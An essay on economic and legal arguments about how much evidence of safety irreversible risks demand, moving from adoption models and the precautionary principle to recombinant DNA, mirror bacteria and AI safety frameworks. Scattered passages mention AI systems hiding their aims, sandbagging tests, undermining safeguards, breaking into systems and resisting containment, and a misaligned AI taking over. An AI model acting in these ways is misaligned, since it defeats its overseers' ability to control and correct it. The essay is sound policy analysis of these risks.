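In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how advanced the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Their example is a school system that can't get rid of language models even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

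In this model, people learn about the risk as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of the chance that one is coming. The best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it will arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per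 cent a year, it should take almost 60.

It may seem odd that a better technology should spread more slowly. The reason is that the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The size of the effect also depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the weight of future gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4 per cent. The present value of a permanent harm that starts at one unit a year, grows at rate $g$ and is subject to a discount rate $\rho$ is

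$$\frac{1}{\rho-g}$$

This comes to about 71 units at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 at 3.8 per cent. Much of the extra caution therefore comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors, or a temporary ban on using the technology where it could do the most harm. They describe their work as a first attempt and say readers should interpret it with caution.

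### Learning by using

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the results of these models depend mostly on what they assume about learning. In his model, from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose there are two periods, and full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 point in each. There is a 30 per cent chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does 4 points of damage per period. Without learning, nobody should adopt it, because the expected result in each period is a loss of 0.2 points. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then withdraw it if it is, they lose 0.2 points on average in the first period and gain 0.7 in the second, so the trial is worthwhile.

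If they can't withdraw AI, they expect to lose 0.2 in both periods. Even then, a partial trial can make sense when the odds are a little better. With a 26 per cent chance of harm, adopting AI in about half the economy and expanding if no harm appears has an expected value of about 0.14, compared with −0.08 for adopting it everywhere at once.

Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which people can discover harm without adopting AI. The table shows how learning affects early adoption. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even if nobody could learn anything more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

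| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt sooner | Optimists delay; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists delay; no change for pessimists |

Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when people can learn only from real use. In the newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) called for small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

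That is good advice for the harms Gans mainly discusses, such as misinformation, disrupted schooling and lost jobs. These grow with use, so a trial in half the economy does roughly half the damage. But if a misaligned AI were able to take over, a single running copy might be enough to do it. A small trial would then carry almost the whole risk, and if the AI did take over, people could not use what they had learned.

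For that kind of AI, developers would have to learn in the lab. Gans points out that lab results are useful only if what developers study there works the same way in the real world. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether it does. The AI break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing, so some of the risk that economists assign to adoption may already be present in the lab, while researchers are trying to measure it.

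In later work, Gans found that holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. But as Tegmark told Ball, nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for rapid growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year that people run it, and that each of those years carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People choose how long to run it. They should stop when

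$$v=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, and $v$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6.

If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, $g/\delta$ is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough for $v$ to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on their risk aversion, which is economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

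| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | To 55 times the present level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, $g/\delta$ falls to 5, which is already below 6, so people shouldn't run the AI at all, whichever row describes them. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The model is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on such figures than for giving an answer. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but no chance if it is 2 per cent.

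With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would be worth only a limited amount, because consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit. But Jones finds that people could reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction if AI cured diseases, since they would be risking years of life to gain more years.

In this model, people know the risk from the start and learn nothing more about it, so waiting has no option value. The calculation therefore applies to the risk that remains once there is nothing useful left to learn. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow safety to improve during a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

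### Sunstein's principle and the costs of precaution

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the economics of options to reformulate the Precautionary Principle. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. They can, however, pay too much for that option. In the worked example, a year of perfect testing is worth buying if it costs no more than 40.5 points on top of the cost of the delay itself.

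The option can be a reliable way to stop the harm instead of a delay. In the same example, this is worth more than a year of perfect testing. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open.

Sunstein (2010) acknowledged in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. Regulators therefore need a narrower meaning, such as a loss of flexibility or the loss of something unique. Otherwise a precautionary principle for irreversible losses would apply to everything, including the precautions themselves.

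Sunstein had already warned that precautions can cause irreversible harm too. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argued that strong versions of the Precautionary Principle give no guidance because there are risks on every side. A strict drug regulator protects patients from dangerous medicines but also keeps good ones from people who may die without them. Frances Kelsey was right to withhold approval of thalidomide, but a regulator who refused every new drug would have let many patients die.

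### The deaths that delay allows

Bostrom, whose 2002 paper helped to make existential risk a subject of study, has since made the most detailed case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

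Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability $x$ that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

This holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

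These limits compare launching now with never launching. When safety research is making progress, waiting can be better. The next table gives the best delay for several starting levels of risk and rates of progress. The rate of progress is the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
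| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People with 40 years left to live on average have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year that deployment is delayed. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk is 20 per cent, the same research lowers it by about two points in the first year, which is close to the 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the delay.

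Bostrom also expects a burst of progress once developers have the finished system to study. Under one set of assumptions, the best pause before launch is about four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 20 per cent. He summarises his advice to build the system quickly and then take time before launching it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also recommends launching sooner if the system passes tests and later if it fails them.

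The mathematician Olle Häggström disagreed, and in *Full speed ahead* (2026) he called accelerating AI under present conditions "abhorrent". Other critics have noticed that Bostrom's first calculation would also justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would still rise slightly. Most people would regard that as monstrous. A heart patient also decides about surgery for himself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone.

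The model also leaves out much of what makes an existential catastrophe so bad. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. He notes that his earlier work showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for future generations if it made extinction less likely. The model concerns deaths, so it also doesn't include a takeover that left people alive but powerless.

The harm from a delay also depends on what else people can do in the meantime. If weaker AI systems, or doctors without AI, found a way to slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence, as Bostrom acknowledges. The 170,000 daily deaths are therefore the most that a day's delay could cause, and the true number could be far lower. But it is unlikely to be zero, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any that a misaligned AI caused.

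### If a less careful developer goes first

A developer that waits can't be sure that its competitors will. To add this to the worked example, suppose that a careful developer waits for a perfect test, but a rival may deploy its own system first. The rival's system is unsafe with probability 15 per cent, and whoever deploys first determines what happens. If the rival goes first, the expected value is

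$$0.85\times110-0.15\times1000=-56.5$$

Let $q$ be the chance of that. Waiting is now worth

$$95(1-q)-56.5q$$

This exceeds the 54.5 from deploying immediately only if $q$ is below about 27 per cent. A developer that cares about safety could therefore have a good reason to hurry. But its rival can reason the same way, and both may underestimate how dangerous their own systems are.

Rivals may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the one willing to accept the most could then decide for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more.

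A rule that applies to every developer would solve this problem, but only as far as governments can enforce it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret projects or to countries that refuse to cooperate, or a government might stop civilian research while its armed forces continued. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He is less worried about a leading developer using its head start for safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is currently only a few months.

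These dangers are a reason to design a pause carefully and to get the main competitors to join it, but they don't show that deploying early is safe. If $q$ is high because every company is hurrying to beat the others, an agreement that lowers $q$ could be worth more to all of them than a head start.

### Infinite losses

Treating the loss of humanity's entire future as infinitely bad, so that no benefit could justify risking it, makes it impossible to compare options that carry that risk. If an unsafe system causes an infinite loss in the worked example, deploying it now has an expected value of minus infinity, whether the chance of danger is 5 per cent or one in a trillion. Waiting for imperfect tests and then deploying has the same value, so better tests would appear to make no difference.

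Never deploying also has a value of minus infinity, because humanity could still die out through a nuclear war or a pandemic, perhaps one that a good AI would have prevented. If a good future is infinitely valuable, the calculation requires subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer.

Economists usually avoid the problem by making every value finite. Acemoglu and Lensman require a discount rate higher than the growth rate, because otherwise the value of the future would be infinite. Jones puts a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. In 2009, Martin Weitzman showed that under some assumptions about climate change, people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to avoid a catastrophe. He suggested capping the loss using a figure based on the value of a human life, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

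Other proposals change the decision rule. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon thought people could treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. This would stop critics from blocking every invention by citing a far-fetched disaster, but it wouldn't justify ignoring AI risk, which many forecasters put well above that level. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. Under his rule, a 5 per cent risk counts for more than a one-in-a-trillion risk, but taken literally, the rule would require people to sacrifice any amount of ordinary welfare for the slightest reduction in risk.

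*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for precautions against the worst case when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, partly because people fail to appreciate how bad a true catastrophe would be and politicians put off costs that bring benefits only much later. With AI, it is hard to say which worst case to guard against, since a ban might also lead to one.

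Using a very large but finite loss seems the most practical solution, because it produces a limit that a regulator could apply. If a safe system is worth $B$ and an unsafe one costs $L$, deploying it is better than never deploying it as long as the chance $p$ that it is unsafe satisfies

$$p<\frac{B}{B+L}$$

With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the limit is about 9 per cent. With a loss of a million, it is about 0.01 per cent. People will disagree about the size of the loss, but any finite figure leaves some risk they could accept. If the loss is infinite, the limit is zero, and developers would have to provide a guarantee against error, which Wildavsky thought impossible for any technology.

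## Stricter rules for irreversible harm in biology, environmental law and AI

Lawmakers and scientists have often had to decide how much evidence to demand when a mistake might be permanent. Most of their rules use irreversibility to identify which risks deserve attention, but very few use it to set how much proof of safety a developer must supply.

### "Serious or irreversible damage"

The best-known rule is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in June 1992. Governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. According to a commentary, *The Rio Declaration*, Principle 15 was the first worldwide statement of the precautionary approach, which centers on anticipating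 harm.

The phrase "serious or irreversible" sets a threshold that excludes a factory that might make a stream smell for a week but includes one that might wipe out a fish species' only population. Because of the "or", serious damage that would heal in twenty years counts just as much as permanent damage. The principle only removes one excuse for doing nothing and doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe, so it is one of the weak versions of precaution that Sunstein thought nobody could reasonably oppose.

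Ten years earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a stricter text, the World Charter for Nature, with only the United States voting against. Under the Charter, people should avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature, whatever the benefits. If an activity poses a significant risk, its proponents must show that the benefits outweigh the possible damage. Irreversibility therefore makes the rule stricter only when the damage is likely, and an activity with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm would probably fall under the milder rule. Neither text is legally binding.

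In a 2006 Australian case, a court turned the Rio wording into a burden of proof. A council in Sydney had refused to let the phone company Telstra put up a mobile phone mast, because residents feared the radiation. The judge, Brian Preston, held that a developer may have to show that a threat of serious or irreversible damage is negligible, but only once there are reasonable scientific grounds for believing in the threat. Even then, the precautions must be proportionate. The mast's emissions were far below the national safety limit, so Telstra won. Preston's approach is a fairly good answer to critics who would block any invention by imagining a tiny chance of catastrophe, because they must first produce some evidence.

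A rule in American wildlife law is closer to what economists mean by option value. While a federal agency is consulting experts about whether a project would endanger a protected species, the Endangered Species Act forbids any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out less harmful alternatives. An agency planning a dam could keep surveying the site and drawing up plans, but it couldn't flood the valley before the consultation ended.

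### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into the cause of an epidemic. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the risk. In July 1974 an academy panel led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called on researchers to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had evidence that these were dangerous. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists had never before voluntarily adopted a moratorium in a new field of research.

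In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead if researchers could contain the organisms. It said the standards of protection should be "greater at the beginning and modified as improvements ...".

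The scientists described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The scientists put even more trust in biological barriers, meaning strains of bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory. They thought these could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but wanted rigorous tests before anyone relied on them. A few experiments had to wait, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins, or growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

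The rule at Asilomar was to match containment to the estimated risk, and nobody demanded a guarantee of safety. Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Their statement doesn't mention irreversibility, but building a whole system around preventing escape suggests they thought escaped organisms would be hard to get back.

### Chargaff's warning

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, thought these precautions missed the point. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he wrote that people could stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2000) quoted the passage in a column about attempts to add new letters to the genetic code. Time's report on the controversy,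 *Doomsday*, quoted his question whether anyone had the right to counteract "irreversibly" the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at Caltech, also warned the government that any hazard from the new organisms would be uniquely irreversible.

So the reply from irreversibility is not new. Eminent scientists used it against a technology that now makes most of the world's insulin.

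Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, replied that the wisdom of evolution had also produced bubonic plague and smallpox, but this didn't address the point that a released organism can't be recalled. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in The Harvard Crimson in 1977, gave a better answer. It argued that the critics had assumed any new organism might well survive and spread, and had forgotten that natural selection determines which organisms do. A laboratory bacterium carrying extra DNA usually grows more slowly than its wild relatives, so an escaped one should soon die out.

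Chargaff was right that nobody can recall an organism once it has established itself, as happened with the cane toads. But scientists could study beforehand whether an organism would establish itself. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin spliced the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. An opponent had sued to stop the study and lost in March 1978. By about then, researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations with no sign of harm to people or the environment.

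Yudkowsky says AI developers can't count on this kind of learning. If the mouse experiment had gone badly, it would have left sick mice in a sealed laboratory. The bacteria also could not detect that they were in a test.

### How the rules loosened

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not taken enough advice from experts on infection, who knew that the usual laboratory strain was unlikely to start an epidemic.

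But the guidelines had no procedure for changing them, and they barely changed for two and a half years. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the research. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it, and none passed. Fredrickson's staff had to write an environmental impact statement, which American law normally required for projects such as dams, on the conjectural hazards of laboratory experiments.

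The revised rules took effect in January 1979 and provided for their own continuous revision and even their "eventual elimination when the need passes". *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the rapid developments that followed.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg's panel asks scientists to postpone certain experiments |
| February 1975 | Most work can resume behind containment; the most dangerous experiments must wait |
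| June 1976 | The NIH turns the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines |
| January 1979 | The NIH exempts many experiments and lowers containment for others |
| January 1980 | Containment falls again for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain in about 80 per cent of studies |
| July 1981 | The NIH exempts research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | The guidelines remain mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, but with fewer restrictions |

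By 1981, David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, had jointly proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

The affair probably set the research back by no more than two or three years. Bacteria were producing human insulin in the laboratory by 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of experiments had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogens.

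People draw opposite lessons from this. Anyone who shares Wildavsky's outlook can say that scientists frightened themselves and the public over nothing. Fredrickson thought people might one day regard the episode as "a social aberration", but he still believed that scientists should respond with caution the next time they faced an uncertain risk. He seems right, because in 1974 nobody knew how the experiments would turn out, and a short delay to find out was reasonable. The freeze after 1976 is harder to defend, because evidence had started to come in by then and the rules included no way to revise them in response.

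The strict bar was temporary partly because the people asking for the pause were the ones who wanted to do the experiments, so they had a strong reason to end it once they felt safe. It also helped that Canada and several European countries agreed to follow the American guidelines, and that most companies complied voluntarily. Most importantly, safe experiments could settle the main question.

### Mirror bacteria

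Biologists are now arguing about mirror bacteria, for which the last of those conditions is much harder to meet. Many molecules exist in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed versions. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, these and all other handed molecules would be reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely detect a mirror infection in people, animals or plants. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't infect mirror ones. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, gave up her own work towards a mirror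 cell. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers in other countries took up the issue.

The argument from natural selection is weaker against this warning than it was against Chargaff's. An ordinary engineered bacterium has to compete with better-adapted relatives, while a mirror bacterium would have very few natural enemies. It might have trouble finding food, since much of what bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists thought it could live on those.

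In 1974 researchers were already doing recombinant DNA experiments, whereas mirror life doesn't exist yet. David Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it might become possible in ten to thirty years. Asilomar let most of the work resume within a year, but the proposed ban on mirror life is open-ended, and testing a mirror bacterium directly would require making one.

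Scientists held follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and by 2026 there was wide agreement on the aim. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, took his title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that pretty much everyone agreed. Yet Ireland found that preventing it was proving difficult. Mirror molecules might make good medicines, and studying them is harmless in itself, so scientists have to decide how far along the road to a whole cell the research should stop. A mirror ribosome, for example, would be a very useful machine for making mirror proteins and also one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Some of the scientists want governments to ban the dangerous work or at least restrict it heavily, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

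This is somewhat encouraging for people who want a ban on superintelligence, because it shows that researchers will give up a goal years in advance over an irreversible risk that nobody has observed. But mirror bacteria are an easier case than AI. Chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without making anything alive, so a ban on mirror bacteria would prevent little useful work. Nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year trying to build them first, as is happening with AI.

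### What a higher standard of evidence would mean for AI

In the simple economic model, the highest risk people should accept falls from about 9 per cent to 0.01 per cent when the possible loss rises from 1,000 points to a million. We can use that difference to estimate how much more evidence an unrecoverable risk calls for.

Suppose that before any testing there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is unsafe. Under the 9 per cent limit, it needs no tests at all. Under the 0.01 per cent limit, it needs very good ones. If the tests pass every safe system and a share $m$ of unsafe ones, the remaining risk after a pass is

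$$\frac{0.05m}{0.95+0.05m}$$

To get this risk below 0.01 per cent, the tests have to miss fewer than about one in 500 unsafe systems. If they miss one in 20, the remaining risk is about 0.26 per cent, or 26 times the limit. The audits with a shared blind spot in the earlier example also missed one in 20, and adding more audits with the same blind spot wouldn't lower that rate.

A rule that accounted for irreversibility would require much more reliable tests when nobody could correct the failure, but none of the main AI rules does this.

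### Irreversibility in the current AI rules

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for deciding which capabilities the company should prepare for before they arrive. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion fits the history of technology fairly well, since people have had trouble correcting harms that happened faster than they could respond, as well as harms that had no remedy.

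OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses irremediability as a criterion for choosing which risks to track, but it doesn't require stronger evidence for a risk because it is irremediable. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Within each area, the safeguards depend on how capable the model is. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the requirements can weaken during a race, when mistakes are more likely.

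The requirement that a risk be "measurable" causes another problem. OpenAI classed several warning signs of misalignment, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining its safeguards, as separate research topics because they didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It is sensible not to base a rule on something nobody can measure. But an AI's aims are hard to measure because it may hide them, and hidden aims are also the main reason to expect that a failure might be unrecoverable.

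Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 with a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. This moved the burden of proof towards the developer, but the decision rested on uncertainty about a severe harm, whether or not people could recover from it. The February 2026 version relies more on published risk reports and makes the commitment to delay much narrower, largely because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

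Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless extra protections are in place. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The thresholds depend on the model's abilities and the severity of the harm, and the framework has no separate standard for irreversible harm.

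The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly mentions irreversibility. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in every case, including loss of control, and look for others. Another risk can qualify as systemic partly because it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The companies must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't require a wider margin for irreversible harms, although that would be a natural requirement.

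California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a very similar threshold. An accident the size of the 1905 boiler explosion in Brockton, which killed 58 people, would meet this threshold, although society recovered completely from that explosion. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require models to meet a particular level of safety.

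| Rule | Where irreversibility comes in | Does it raise the evidence required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Helps decide which capabilities to track | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No separate role | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No separate role | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Helps decide which additional risks are systemic | No |
| California's SB 53 | None | No |

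Chargaff complained in the 1970s that the NIH shouldn't regulate research it also paid for. The conflict of interest is worse in AI, since the companies that wrote the first three of these rules earn money by releasing models. AI also has no equivalent of the Telstra ruling to establish when a developer has to prove that an irreversible threat is negligible and when it can ignore one as far-fetched.

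### Is a bar that nobody can meet just a ban?

Some people think the only adequate bar is one that stops development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on work towards superintelligence, with monitoring of powerful computer chips. They suggest requiring supervision for any cluster above a threshold, which could be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They also want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by Tegmark's institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and strong public support.

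One objection is that a safety standard requiring proof that a superintelligence won't take over is effectively a ban if no one knows how to prove it. Supporters of the standard should admit this, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

But a ban can be a reasonable result of a reasonable standard. Berg and colleagues also banned some experiments with the containment then available. Researchers knew that weaker strains of bacteria and better evidence about infection would change that answer, and they could obtain both. The objection is much stronger against a standard that doesn't specify what would satisfy it, or one that no amount of research could meet, such as a demand for zero risk.

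The Statement falls in between. Its conditions can be met, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed or what the scientists would need to see. The NIH guidelines stayed unchanged after the people who wrote them knew they were too strict, and far more people would oppose relaxing a prohibition on superintelligence. If governments adopt one, they should write down what evidence would be enough to lift it and set dates for reviewing it.

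The evidence might still be impossible to produce. Clean test results can't bring the remaining risk down to 0.01 per cent if the tests share a blind spot, so developers would probably need a theory of why a system is safe, or a way to read its aims directly. Ball's point that nobody can learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building much of it also applies here. Whether the ban is then worth keeping depends on the likelihood of disaster and the harm done by waiting, including the deaths that a good AI could have prevented.

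### Risks before release

Another objection is that a pre-deployment standard applies too late if "deployment" means release to the public. The breaches of Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both involved models that OpenAI was using internally. A company could apply an extremely strict standard to its products and still lose control of a system it never meant to sell.

The question became more urgent in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training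 new models.

One idea under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies that develop them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

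The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't give the test results, so outsiders can't judge how severe the failures were. But Anthropic's answer is correct whatever the details. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its own successor, which is more than most customers would give it. If the critical try comes during a period of rapid AI research, it will probably happen inside a company, before anyone has applied for permission to release anything. Keeping models internal also means fewer outsiders can notice a fault, and it was outsiders who contained the Hugging Face break-in.

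Keeping a model internal reduces misuse, since terrorists can't ask it for advice. Its developers can also still switch it off, provided the means of correction work. But keeping it internal does little about the risk that matters most for the irreversibility argument.

Some existing rules already cover companies' internal use of AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's rules cover the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. But these rules mostly require reports or the company's own review, and none requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before using a dangerous model internally.

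Biologists applied their rules at a better stage. The Asilomar levels covered the experiment, so a researcher needed the right containment before making the organism, years before anyone thought of selling a product. A similar rule for AI could set one standard before a large training run, another before a model gets internet access or works on its successor, and another before release. Developers would have the least evidence at the earliest stage, because they can't test a model they haven't trained. They would have to predict its abilities from smaller models and prepare for it to be more capable than they expect. Berg and colleagues faced the same problem with organisms that didn't exist yet, and they responded by starting with strict containment rules.

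### Past technologies under the same bar

Critics say that strict standards would have stopped every useful invention. That claim is easy to check for a standard that applies only when there are reasonable grounds, before an invention is used, to fear an unrecoverable outcome.

| Technology | Worst outcome with reasonable grounds beforehand | Would the bar have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and aircraft | Local deaths | No |
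| Vaccines | Harm to patients | No |
| Leaded petrol | Widespread poisoning | No |
| CFCs | Almost nothing, until 1974 | No |
| Cane toads | Permanent damage to wildlife | No |
| Recombinant DNA | A new epidemic | Perhaps some experiments, for a few years |
| Large nuclear arsenals | The collapse of civilisation | Probably |

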